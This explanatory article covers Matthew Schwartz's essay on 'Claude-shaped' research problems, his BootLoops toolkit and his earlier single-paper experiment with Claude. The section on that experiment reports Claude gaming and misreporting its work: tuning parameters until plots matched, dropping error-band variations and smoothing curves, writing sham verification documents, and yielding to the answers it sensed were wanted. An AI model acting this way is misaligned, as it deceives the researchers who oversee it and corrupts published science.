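# Matthew Schwartz's "Claude-shaped science" and the BootLoops toolkit

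## The essay, its author and the software released with it

*Claude-shaped science* (2026) is an essay by Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard University, about how scientists can get useful work out of current AI models. Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, published it as a guest post on its website on 1 October 2026. On the same day, Schwartz released version 1.0 of BootLoops, a collection of programs that an AI model can use to do exact mathematical calculations, and a paper describing it, *BootLoops* (2026). The programs were already in use. DeepTech深科技 reported in *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026) that Schwartz and 19 collaborators had sifted through about 400 candidate problems with Claude and finished 36 manuscripts in three months, in 18 fields, including cosmology, population genetics, economics and linguistics.

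Schwartz argues that scientists gain more by looking for problems that suit the models, which he calls "Claude-shaped", than by pressing the models to work like scientists. According to DeepTech深科技, a typical Claude-shaped problem is a question that one field is stuck on even though mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists have long had a method that would settle it. Anthropic's summary at the head of the essay adds the important qualification that the links Claude found to other sciences were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those sciences steered the work towards questions their colleagues care about.

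Schwartz released BootLoops for free on the code-sharing site GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Where he modified other groups' open-source programs, their original licences still apply. Apart from those borrowed programs, AI wrote the package. Claude also helped to write the paper, for which Schwartz takes full responsibility. The toolkit covers four kinds of work: finding formulas for the integrals of particle physics, comparing statistical hypotheses, checking every case in a finite set, and redoing ordinary computer arithmetic with a guarantee on the error. The paper mostly describes these tools. Its own results are thirty particle-physics integrals and the solution of one old problem about random walks. The findings on forests, genes and Medicare ratings are in separate manuscripts, seventeen of which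 Schwartz cites as companion papers.

### Matthew Schwartz

Schwartz works on quantum field theory, the mathematical framework physicists use to describe elementary particles and the forces between them, and has written a textbook on it. In an earlier guest essay for Anthropic, *Vibe physics*, he introduced himself as a Harvard professor and a principal investigator at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, a US National Science Foundation centre. He was using machine learning well before language models became good at physics. His first paper with modern machine-learning methods, in 2016, was an early application of deep learning to particle physics. In a 2022 article in *Nature Reviews Physics*, he compared how fast AI and humans evolve, and argued that communicating understanding between machines and people would become a basic problem. He has since tried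 to push AI towards symbolic work, which means manipulating formulas rather than analysing numerical data.

BootLoops grew out of Schwartz's research on Feynman integrals, his specialty. To predict how likely an outcome is when particles collide, physicists add up many contributions, each of which is a Feynman integral. Some are very hard to calculate directly. In 2024 Schwartz, Holmfridur Hannesdottir, Andrew McLeod and Cristian Vergu published *Applications of the Landau bootstrap*, on a method that works out where an integral can become singular (infinite or otherwise badly behaved) and uses those places to narrow down its possible formulas. In *Analytic regression of Feynman integrals from high-precision numerical sampling* (2025), Oscar Barrera, Schwartz and three colleagues computed an integral's value to a great many digits and then searched for a formula that reproduces them. Schwartz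 combined the two methods to form the core of BootLoops.

This affects how much readers can rely on his judgment. According to DeepTech深科技, he could tell at once whether a breakthrough Claude announced in physics was real, and often it was nonsense. When Claude announced a major result in a field he did not know, he could not argue with it, and he looked for people who could.

### His ties to Anthropic

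In the acknowledgments of the BootLoops paper, Schwartz states that Anthropic funded the project, but that BootLoops is not an official Anthropic project and Anthropic does not endorse its results or views. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), which reran the calculations behind thousands of published economics papers, states that Schwartz "worked as a contractor for Anthropic" on that project, again without the company's endorsement. Some press reports call him a visiting researcher at Anthropic, but neither disclosure uses that title, and both papers list his affiliation as Harvard.

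The same company made the model, funded the project and published the essay about it. That is a good reason for caution about Schwartz's impressions of working with Claude, but a much weaker reason to doubt a formula that anyone can test on their own computer. Funding could matter more in the choice of what to write up, and there was a lot of room for choice, with 36 manuscripts from some 400 candidates.

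### Some terms

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a large body of text to write prose, mathematics and computer code. Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are examples. By itself, such a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop in which the model issues a command, a computer executes it, and the model reads the output and decides what to do next. For example, an agent that receives a new integral in BootLoops first works out what sort of functions the answer should contain, then runs the programs that determine the answer. If no existing program can do a step, the agent writes a new one and tests it on cases with known answers. The programs, not the model, compute every number.

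A harness is software for operating a language model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples, used mainly for programming. BootLoops is a harness in the sense that it gives the model scientific programs and written instructions on what each one does, when to use it and how to test its answer. It can also run inside another harness. Working on one problem does not change the model or make it better at the next, but the programs Claude writes stay in the toolkit for later problems and later models.

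Schwartz mentions several earlier harnesses for science built by other groups. One of them, the AI Scientist of 2024, takes a machine-learning project from the idea to the written paper. BootLoops is less ambitious in that it assumes a human will supervise the model and set the targets and standards. In principle, users can choose any model. *Cessez d'apprendre Python*, on the French technology site Goodtech, lists Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models as compatible. But Claude ran the computations in Schwartz's paper, so the paper gives only indirect evidence about the other models.

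The contrast between exact calculation and Monte Carlo estimation runs through the whole project, and a pair of dice is enough to explain it. What is the chance that two dice add up to seven? Six of the 36 equally likely throws do, so the answer is exactly 1/6. The Monte Carlo method, which takes its name from the casino, gets at the same number by random sampling. A computer simulates 10,000 throws and counts the sevens. The fraction it reports will typically miss 1/6 by about 0.004, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of throws:

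$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{6},\; n = 10{,}000.$$

Each further correct digit therefore costs a hundred times as many throws. Thirty digits would take about $10^{59}$ of them.

The odds for two dice are easy to calculate exactly, but for many quantities in science the exact method is so hard, or so little known in the field concerned, that researchers normally use simulation. People who design adaptive clinical trials, in which the rules let researchers change course as results come in, usually simulate a few thousand trials to estimate how often a design will give a wrong answer. Other scientists do not use sampling, but they rely on ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds every intermediate result, and do not track how the rounding errors add up. Schwartz aims to use BootLoops to replace both practices with an exact number, a formula, or a number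 with a proven limit on its error.

Goodtech told its readers that every numerical result from BootLoops comes with a traceable error certificate, which is a stronger claim than Schwartz makes. He has exact formulas for the particle-physics integrals, but his evidence that they are the right formulas is that each one agrees numerically with a separate computation of the same integral, normally to thirty digits or more. He points out that this is not a symbolic proof. An exact answer is also only as good as the equation behind it. If a theory describes forests badly, solving its equation exactly removes the noise but does not improve the description.

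The last distinction is between a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper. Scientists often make a manuscript public before a journal has accepted it. This early version is called a preprint, or in economics a working paper. Before a journal publishes the manuscript, the editor asks specialists, called referees, to look for mistakes and judge whether the result is worth printing. The companion papers to BootLoops were released as preprints on the project's own website. The economics study is a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation that circulates such papers for discussion without refereeing them. How much the lack of refereeing matters depends on the manuscript. A computer is better than a referee at confirming thirty digits, but it can't help decide whether ecologists should care about the answer, and the judgement of other ecologists is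 hard to replace for that.

### Timeline, March to December 2026

- 23 March: Anthropic publishes Schwartz's *Vibe physics* (2026), his account of supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a single particle-physics paper in two weeks. He had the first full draft in December 2025.
- Around 10 June: Claude Fable 5 is newly available, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posts his first impressions of it.
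- 30 June: Anthropic releases Claude Science, a desktop application that runs analyses on a scientist's own machine. A University of Virginia researcher tried it the same day, in *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), and it worked for a couple of hours without intervention. Schwartz later compares BootLoops to it.
- Summer: Schwartz builds BootLoops with Claude. According to DeepTech深科技, he starts by having Fable 5 gather methods scattered over several programming languages into one framework. As the toolkit grows he prompts Claude to look for problems beyond physics, as Zinner recounts in *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (2026).
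- 23 September: Schwartz and the economists Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro date their working paper on economics research.
- 25 September: Anthropic publishes another physics guest post, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). Its author, the science writer and former physicist Matt von Hippel, had challenged AI companies with a very large calculation from his old subfield, and Claude completed it about a month later.
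- 1 October: *Claude-shaped science*, BootLoops 1.0 and the paper appear. The model that helped to write the paper is Claude Fable 5.1.
- 17 November: Anthropic announces, in *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026), that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems connected with the search for a quantum theory of gravity. Fable 5.2 is still the company's strongest public model in early December.

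Schwartz's two essays are harder to compare because he switched from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 between them. According to DeepTech深科技, he had to correct Opus 4.5's text sentence by sentence and keep pulling the model back from side tracks and dead ends. In October he described what happened once he stopped fighting the model and let it find problems that suited it. The two essays alone don't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of problems and how much from the newer model.

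## The earlier test: one physics paper written through Claude in two weeks

In the last two weeks of December 2025, before he went looking for Claude-shaped problems, Schwartz took a problem from his own field and had Claude Opus 4.5 work through it as a graduate student would. Anthropic published his account, *Vibe physics*, in March 2026 as one of the two pieces that opened its science blog. The parts about success call for the same caution as his later essay, but the parts about failure, which fill much of the account, are easier to believe because they run against Anthropic's interest.

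### The physics problem

When an electron and a positron (its antiparticle) collide at high energy, they destroy each other and a spray of new particles comes out. The C-parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the shape of the spray. Each pair of particles contributes according to the angle $\theta$ between them and the share $x$ of the total energy that each carries:

$$C = 3\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j \sin^2\theta_{ij}.$$

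$C$ is 0 when two particles fly off back to back and 1 when a spray of particles spreads evenly in all directions. For three particles, $C$ is at most 3/4, which occurs when they share the energy equally and leave at 120° to each other.

That maximum causes trouble. Physicists calculate how often each value of $C$ occurs in successive approximations. The first allows only three particles, so its curve drops from a finite height to zero at $C = 3/4$. The second allows a fourth particle, which can push $C$ above 3/4, but just above the edge the formula goes wrong. If $c = \tfrac{8}{3}(C - \tfrac{3}{4})$ measures the distance from the edge, the second approximation contains

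$$\left(\frac{\alpha_s}{2\pi}\right)^2 A\left[\tfrac{17}{3}\ln^2 c + \tfrac{47}{6}\ln c\right],$$

where $\alpha_s \approx 0.118$ is the strength of the strong nuclear force and $A \approx 7.64$ sets the height of the drop. As $c$ shrinks, the squared logarithm grows without limit. At $c = 0.001$ this supposed correction is already about four times the height of the first approximation just below the edge. Later approximations contain still higher powers of the same logarithm. The cure, called resummation, is to add up the largest logarithms from all the approximations at once. Their sum is finite, and the spike turns into a smooth slope called a Sudakov shoulder.

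Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber first described such shoulders in 1997. Claude summarised their paper for the project in *Detailed Review of Original C-Parameter Literature*, a file Anthropic has put online. In 2022, Arindam Bhattacharya, Schwartz and Xiaoyuan Zhang carried out the resummation for two related measures of shape, which made the C-parameter an obvious next case. Claude's notes on that work are in a second file, *Detailed Review of the Thrust/HJM Shoulder Paper*.

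Schwartz picked it for that reason. Second-year theory students at Harvard usually start with a follow-up to earlier work, where the method already exists and the adviser can check every step. He reasoned that if an AI model couldn't do a project like that, it certainly couldn't do the open-ended ones that come later. He was confident he could do this calculation himself.

### Rules and numbers

Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then limited himself to giving Claude Code text instructions. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 if those had also come from text prompts alone.

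The three models drew up a plan together, which Claude split into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote up each task in its own file and each stage in a summary, so it could look up earlier results without keeping them in its working context. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. Claude also compiled EVENT2, an old program that simulates these collisions, and used it to generate numbers to compare with the theory. By the end of the third day, it had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft.

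The project took 270 sessions, 110 drafts and about 36 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), plus about 40 hours of computing for the simulations. Schwartz estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising. The log contains 51,248 messages, or about fifteen for every minute of his time, so most must have been automatic steps rather than prompts he typed.

Schwartz estimates that the same paper would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026), a Harvard report on an April panel where Schwartz spoke, gives similar figures. Schwartz says the project accelerated his research tenfold, which is near the top of the range of roughly six to eleven times that comes from comparing two weeks with three to five months. The one-year figure often quoted alongside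 the two weeks is for work with a student and includes time spent teaching.

### The failures and how he caught them

Schwartz could catch some of Claude's failures without using any physics. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after doing only seven of the fourteen tasks in the first. It also kept leaving results out of the draft, so before each new section he told it to go through its task files one by one. These checks often found formulas in the paper that didn't match Claude's own notes.

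By 22 December the draft looked professional. Schwartz (2025) named Claude as his co-author in *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder* and reported agreement with both Catani and Webber's result and the simulation. When he then read the draft closely, a term containing the logarithm of 3 looked wrong to him. When pressed, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". Schwartz found that it had been adjusting parameters until the plots matched instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree, and he writes that it "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice".

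The hoping is Schwartz's interpretation. Claude's confessions are also weak evidence on their own, since he found that under pressure it would eventually give whatever answer he seemed to want. But the drafts support his account. One ingredient of the calculation, the soft anomalous dimension, describes how the contribution of low-energy gluons (the particles that carry the strong force) changes with the energy scale. The December draft gives it as $12C_F + 2\beta_0$, and presents this as a direct calculation that agrees with a separate consistency condition. In the finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), it is $2(2C_F + C_A)\ln 3$. With the standard values of these constants, that is about 31 in the draft and 12 in the paper. Different conventions may explain part of the gap. But $\beta_0$ depends on the number of types of quark,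 and a direct calculation at this level involves a single gluon and no extra quarks, so $\beta_0$ shouldn't be in the answer. It does appear if one works backwards from the draft's consistency condition, so the reported agreement probably didn't check anything.

The error band was a plainer case of faking. Theorists estimate how far a prediction might be off by varying three somewhat arbitrary energy scales in the calculation, called hard, jet and soft, and seeing how much the curve moves. Schwartz asked for all three, but Claude dropped the hard variations because they made the band too wide, and altered the curve to make it smoother. The graph looked as he would have hoped, and someone who had never made such a band would have had little reason to question it. After that he decided to check every step himself. The band in the finished paper includes the hard scale and extends about 15 to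 20 per cent either way near the shoulder.

The worst error was in the paper's central formula, and even Schwartz didn't see it at first. A factorization formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. This one has a part for the production of the three original particles, one for the narrow jet that grows out of each, and one for low-energy radiation. Claude had copied the jet part from a different physical system without changing it. The standard jet function depends only on a jet's total mass. Near the shoulder, the C-parameter depends on how far the particles in the jet stray from the plane of the three jets, so it needs a new function. Schwartz spent hours confirming that this was the problem. He then told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles, which it did.

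The usual tests had not exposed the mistake. The December draft, written before Schwartz found it, already agreed with Catani and Webber's 1997 result. In the finished paper, the extra terms from the new jet function cancel against terms from low-energy radiation in the quantity Catani and Webber calculated. A wrong jet function can therefore still give the known answer if the radiation terms contain a matching error. Only someone who understood what the jet function was supposed to measure was likely to notice the mistake.

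Smaller failures continued to the end. When Schwartz asked for proof that the formulas reduced to the known lower-order result, Claude wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. Comparing the documents with the paper was enough to catch this. The draft also asserted without justification how low-energy radiation changes $C$. The setup looked wrong to Schwartz, and when he made Claude start over, the dependence came out quadratic instead of linear. Claude also failed to program a more accurate version of the resummation. It kept replacing the formula with a simpler one modelled on other examples, which took hours of debugging to discover. The finished paper leaves the more accurate version for future work.

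As a first check, Schwartz had GPT and Gemini review each calculation after Claude wrote it out in full. Agreement among the three models was usually a good sign, but he found a few places where all of them had missed terms. None could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray $\log 4\pi$. Claude also failed to identify the tests a specialist would run. Once Schwartz named them, Claude ran them all, and every one turned up bugs. Each took it about five minutes, while a student new to them might need two weeks.

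He tried to prevent some of this in advance. In Claude's standing instructions, he banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency", which it used to skip steps, and told it to show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. That helped a little, but asking it to check its work repeatedly helped more. Claude tended to stop after finding one error, so he kept asking until it found nothing new.

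### How much one case can show

The experiment shows that a series of text prompts could get Opus 4.5 to produce a complete, technical physics paper, but not how often that would happen. Schwartz ran one project, chose it because he could check it, and had no comparison, such as a student or colleague doing the same calculation without AI. The time savings are based on his estimates.

The rule against pasting in his own work also didn't separate his contribution from Claude's as cleanly as it seems to. A prompt that tells the model which part of the formula is wrong draws on hours of expert work, even though it contains no equations. The finished paper credits Claude with all the calculations, including the one for low-energy radiation, and thanks GPT and Gemini for helpful contributions. According to the essay, GPT solved the hardest integral in the radiation calculation and Claude incorporated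 the solution.

Most public assessment of the physics has been informal. Duraisamy (2026) wrote in a blog post that the work was "not a toy demo", after confirming this with physics colleagues. Schwartz says that people are using the paper and that a follow-up will compare it with experimental data. Anthropic's copy of the essay carried no correction notice in November 2026. Agreement with the 1997 result and the simulation supports the main logarithms, though the December draft shows that such agreement is limited evidence.

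The paper acknowledges that the corrected curve still has a small jump at $C = 3/4$, well inside the error band. Data from LEP, the electron-positron collider that CERN closed in 2000, are sparse in this region, so a precise test may have to wait for a new machine. A few errors also remain after 110 drafts. For example, the main text gives the product of two jet directions as 3 instead of 3/2, but this doesn't affect the result because the appendix uses the correct value in the integral. The paper also corrects a misprint in a formula from the earlier literature.

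Schwartz's best-known conclusion was that language models had reached the level of a second-year graduate student by December 2025. *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), a post on a physics blog, repeated the comparison, adding that this student never tires or complains but needs close checking. The comparison fairly describes the kind of project Claude could finish under supervision, but it is misleading about how Claude worked, as Schwartz's own examples show. Claude did a student's two-week check in five minutes. It also handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect, which no student of his would have done. The difference matters to an adviser because a struggling student usually takes longer or asks for help, while Claude's wrong results arrived as quickly and looked as finished as its right ones.

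This helps explain why Schwartz later said he had "stopped fighting" Claude. The problem required a long chain of dependent steps, in notation that differed from the textbooks. Claude was good at short tasks whose results could be checked quickly, such as algebra, coding and curve fitting. Over longer stretches, it went back to textbook conventions even after writing down the right ones, and lost track of the goal. Schwartz's supervision mostly consisted of keeping Claude to a way of working that suited him and the problem. By March he had relaxed his rules and was writing his papers himself again, partly because he enjoys it, while Claude worked on four or five projects at once. He said that most of the ambitious ones failed. He didn't change how he chose problems until BootLoops.

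## The argument for choosing problems that suit the model

Schwartz opens *Claude-shaped science* by saying that anyone can follow the trend lines and speak confidently about AI revolutionising science, but academics who try the models in their own work often feel a disconnect. This difference in tone was already clear in March 2026, when MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* reported predictions by the heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of a golden era of discovery in the next ten years, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described itself as cautiously ambivalent. Scientists who assessed Claude Science that summer liked many of its features but thought its reasoning needed work,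 as Mackenzie reported in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*.

Scientists' current use of AI is partly consistent with Schwartz's advice. In Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), economists analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. The main finding, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and less on the problems they say are hardest. They pick tasks that suit the model, but within research problems they chose for other reasons. Schwartz wants them to choose research problems that suit the model as well.

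### The argument step by step

The reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Current language models know something about every science, write code well, and get through papers and data far faster than people.
2. They are poor at other parts of a scientist's job, such as keeping to a goal through a long project and judging which results matter.
3. A scientist who makes a model work like a colleague therefore spends much of the effort on what the model does badly.
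4. Scientists can do little about a model's weaknesses, but they can choose which problems to give it.
5. Many problems need mostly what models do well, because a method for solving them already exists in a field that the people with the problem don't know.
6. So scientists will get more from current models by looking for such problems than by pressing the models to work like scientists.

Schwartz's March experiment supports the second and third premises. The fifth needs much more evidence, which he tries to supply with the 36 manuscripts. Even if all five are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also requires that the problems a model can solve are worth about as much as the ones the scientist gives up. For example, it would be a mistake to give up one hard problem that a whole field wants solved for a hundred easy ones that nobody cares about.

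### Impedance mismatch

Schwartz takes his name for the trouble from physics. Impedance is a measure of how hard one has to push a system to get it moving at a given speed. A heavy rope has a higher impedance than a light one under the same tension. If someone ties the two together and shakes the free end of the light rope, a wave travels to the knot, where part of it continues into the heavy rope and the rest bounces back. DeepTech深科技 reports Schwartz's comparison in words only. The formula for the share of the power that bounces back is standard textbook physics, and the ropes and numbers are an illustration added here:

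$$R = \left(\frac{Z_2 - Z_1}{Z_2 + Z_1}\right)^2.$$

If the heavy rope's impedance $Z_2$ is nine times the light rope's impedance $Z_1$, then $R = (8/10)^2 = 0.64$, so the knot reflects 64% of the power and transmits 36%. With equal impedances, it reflects nothing. Swapping the two ropes leaves $R$ unchanged, and each rope carries waves well on its own, so the loss comes from the mismatch between them.

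In Schwartz's analogy, the two systems are what scientists want and what AI is good at. The incoming wave is the scientist's effort, including prompts, explanations and hours of supervision. The part that gets through is usable science, and the part that bounces back is text to correct, side tracks and restarts. Choosing a Claude-shaped problem corresponds to matching the impedances.

Schwartz sums up the mismatch by saying that Claude and GPT are good at science but are not scientists. Goodtech explains that a scientist also has to decide which questions deserve an answer. By its account, a model can write code and search archives very quickly, but it can't judge by itself whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing, so treating it like a doctoral student doesn't work. This view is quite different from Schwartz's own comparison with a second-year graduate student in March, and from how AI companies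 describe their systems. A week before publishing the essay, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. On this point Schwartz is closer to critics of such claims than to Anthropic. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* covers the announcement and the critics' complaint that companies now present AI as a discoverer in its own right, when new knowledge really comes from people working together with a growing set of tools.

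The comparison has limits. Nobody has measured an equivalent of impedance for physicists, so the 64% can't be used to estimate how much effort scientists waste. A more serious limit is that a reflected wave is easy to notice, while a model's mistakes often end up in its output and look just like good results.

The six steps leave out another remedy from physics, in which engineers join two badly matched systems with a layer of intermediate impedance. For the ropes, a middle section with impedance $\sqrt{1 \times 9} = 3$ that is a quarter of a wavelength long cancels the reflection completely, though only for waves near that wavelength. BootLoops plays a similar role by supplying a model with tested programs, as does a specialist who turns a model's result into a question that colleagues care about. If the manuscripts succeed, part of the reason may be the toolkit and the specialists rather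 than the choice of problem.

### What makes a problem Claude-shaped

Schwartz had particular reasons for thinking that his method for Feynman integrals suited AI, which DeepTech深科技 reports. Together with his general description of a Claude-shaped problem, they give three criteria:

- A method exists, but in a field that the people with the problem don't know.
- The work draws on several disciplines, more than almost any one person has mastered, and takes a great deal of programming.
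- The answer is easy to check. With a Feynman integral, anyone can run two short programs and compare the formula with the original integral digit by digit.

The star ratings of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, are a good example. Under the rules, Medicare turns quality scores into stars by dividing them into bands so that the scores within each band are as close together as possible. But the calculation uses a shortcut that can stop before it reaches the best division, as Schwartz explains in the BootLoops paper. A method published in 1958 always finds the best one. A sceptic can use simple arithmetic to check whether this method's bands are tighter than the shortcut's.

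The March project fits the criteria poorly. Its method came from Schwartz's own field, and agreement with known results failed to expose a wrong formula. But DeepTech深科技 uses "Claude-shaped" more loosely, for a problem that doesn't meet all three criteria. It applies the term to the project that reran published economics papers. That project borrowed no exotic method and mainly needed a huge amount of careful work at machine speed.

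None of the three criteria concerns whether the answer matters to anyone. A problem can meet them all and still bore specialists, as Claude's first results in ecology and genetics did.

### The convex hull

In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz puts the idea of borrowed methods in geometric terms. Hammer some nails into a board and stretch a rubber band around all of them. The area inside the band is called the convex hull of the nails. It contains every weighted average of their positions $x_i$:

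$$\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\}.$$

The nails stand for what people already know, and the space between them stands for combinations of one field's method with another field's question. Schwartz writes that the hull is "enormous and much of it is unvisited", because for many pairings hardly anyone knows both fields. The 18 fields of his manuscripts alone give $18 \times 17 = 306$ ways to pair one field's methods with another's questions, and each field has many of both.

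In this picture, a model that only combines existing knowledge can fill the hull but never enlarge it, because an average of points inside the hull is also inside it. Schwartz accepts this limit, saying that he isn't trying to push out the deepest boundaries of knowledge and that no single ingredient of his methods is new. But he overstates the case near the end of the paper when he calls the possibilities "unbounded", since the convex hull of a finite number of points is always bounded.

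Work inside the hull can still be important. The random-walk problem that Schwartz and his colleagues solved with BootLoops had been open since 1939, even though the techniques in their solution already existed.

Some critics think that the most important science happens outside the problems that suit the model. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, accepts that computers make discoveries in closed spaces, where the data are clean or the rules fixed, including discoveries that people lack the speed or endurance to make. He illustrates the limit with BACON, a 1980s program that was supposed to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, and people had already decided what counted as data. According to Collins, scientists facing something unforeseen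 have to invent new language for it, and only members of their community can do that.

虎嗅网's *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business and technology site, makes a related point about a picture of knowledge as a vast table with most of its cells empty. The picture is misleading because someone has to choose the columns first. Concepts such as entropy, the gene and the field gave science new columns, which changed what counted as a question. The hull picture has the same limitation. A rubber band on a flat board encloses an area but has no height, and a new concept adds height, which averaging points on the board cannot do.

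This limits what Schwartz's strategy can achieve, but it doesn't refute his case for it, since he only promises to fill the hull. The picture also doesn't show that language models can only recombine. AI proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 are hard to describe as mere recombination, though Collins could reply that mathematics is a closed space.

### Who sets the agenda

Choosing problems to suit a tool gives the tool's maker some influence over what scientists study. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, warns that AI companies want different things from science than universities do. They are under pressure to deliver the best models, impress investors and earn back enormous investments, and solving hard scientific problems helps with all three. Anthropic has an interest in scientists adapting their research to Claude.

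There is also some evidence that AI narrows research. 虎嗅网 describes a *Nature* study of 41.3 million natural-science papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish more, collect more citations and lead projects earlier. But as AI spread, the range of topics across science shrank by 4.63%, and interaction between scientists fell by 22%. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that the study counts many kinds of machine learning as AI. The study is therefore weaker evidence about agents that carry methods between fields than about scientists crowding into areas with plenty of data.

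The best reply is that scientists have always chosen problems partly by what their instruments could do. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Context Widows* compares language models to Galileo's telescope and argues that the institutions that adopt a technology decide how people use it. Using Claude tended to widen Schwartz's research, taking him from particle physics into ecology and linguistics. He didn't leave the choice of problems entirely to Claude. When it kept to logarithms, the simplest functions that appear in Feynman integrals, he pushed it towards much harder elliptic functions. ChatGPT users seem to keep some control too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that scientists often ask AI what to investigate but usually supply the specific question themselves.

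This reply is more convincing for one professor than for a whole profession. Schwartz has tenure and can drop a Claude-shaped problem that turns out to be dull. If universities and funders began to expect dozens of manuscripts every few months, younger scientists would find it hard to spend five years on a question that no model can help with.

### Whether the mismatch will last

Anthropic's summary of the essay defines Claude-shaped problems as those that suit the "current generation" of language models, so the category changes as the models do. If later models can pursue a goal for months and tell which results matter, the second premise fails and researchers don't need to choose problems so carefully.

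Some of the mismatch may be harder to remove. Mol attributes the models' strength in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts many tasks whose answers a computer can check, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. No computer can check whether ecologists will find a result interesting, so progress in that kind of judgement could be slower. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a review published in December, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and interdisciplinary innovation. The last of these fits oddly with Schwartz's experience, since finding links between fields is the part he is happiest to leave to the model.

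Schwartz's argument doesn't depend on the mismatch being permanent. His advice is about how to use current models, and he built BootLoops so that later models can run it. It would be more awkward for his argument if the good problems ran out. A field needs to import a method only once, and other physicists had already solved the easy cases of the bootstrap before Claude came along. The supply would last only if better models made new problems solvable faster than the old ones ran out.

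### Breadth of knowledge or easy checking

Schwartz says that the thesis of the BootLoops paper is the untapped potential in how much AI models know across different fields. Yet DeepTech深科技 reports easy checking as the most important of his reasons for thinking that Feynman integrals suit AI, and there is a good case that checking does most of the work. Suppose that it costs $g$ to have a model produce an answer and $c$ to check it, and that a fraction $p$ of the answers are right. If the check is reliable, each correct answer costs on average

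$$\frac{g + c}{p}.$$

In an invented example where one answer in ten is right and producing answers takes almost no time, a five-minute check gives a correct result about every 50 minutes. If each check takes a specialist a week, the same model gives a correct result about every ten weeks. Knowing more fields might double $p$, but the specialist's check takes hundreds of times longer than the five-minute one.

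Successes that need little breadth support this view. FunSearch, which Schwartz cites as an earlier harness, found new constructions in combinatorics by pairing a language model with a program that scores its proposals. Von Hippel chose his nine-loop challenge because physicists knew in principle how to do it, and the only apparent obstacle was the amount of computing. Claude completed it while working within a single field.

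But many of the answers were just as easy to check before Claude, and nobody had found them. According to DeepTech深科技, Schwartz knew of no elliptic Feynman integral that anyone had solved using only the bootstrap. The method would have worked, but no one had combined the necessary knowledge, which was scattered over too many disciplines. People can trust the new formulas because they can check them, but the breadth of knowledge required better explains why the formulas had not already been found.

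Claude's programming speed complicates the comparison. Claude took about 20 minutes to reproduce a calculation from one of Schwartz's old papers, and Schwartz had spent weeks writing the original program. That didn't require knowledge from a distant field. But Claude also noticed that one step was inefficient and replaced it with an optimal algorithm that Schwartz hadn't known. To separate the effect of fast programming from that of finding connections between fields, someone could give a model the same problems with and without the name of the right method. If naming the method made little difference, finding the connection wasn't the hard part. The BootLoops paper doesn't include such a test.

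The answer matters most to scientists whose results are expensive to check. Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often test a candidate solution as soon as a model produces it, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the tollbooth. If a biologist already has a year of experiments waiting, a model that finds ten more promising ideas in distant fields may only make the queue longer.

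## How BootLoops works

Results in Schwartz's own field are easy to check partly because of how he divides the work in BootLoops. The language model writes commands and code, and ordinary programs produce the answer. Anyone can rerun these programs without the model, and Schwartz describes them as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Many earlier successes of AI in science instead replaced a calculation with a neural network. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, and the network's output is the answer.

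### Who does what

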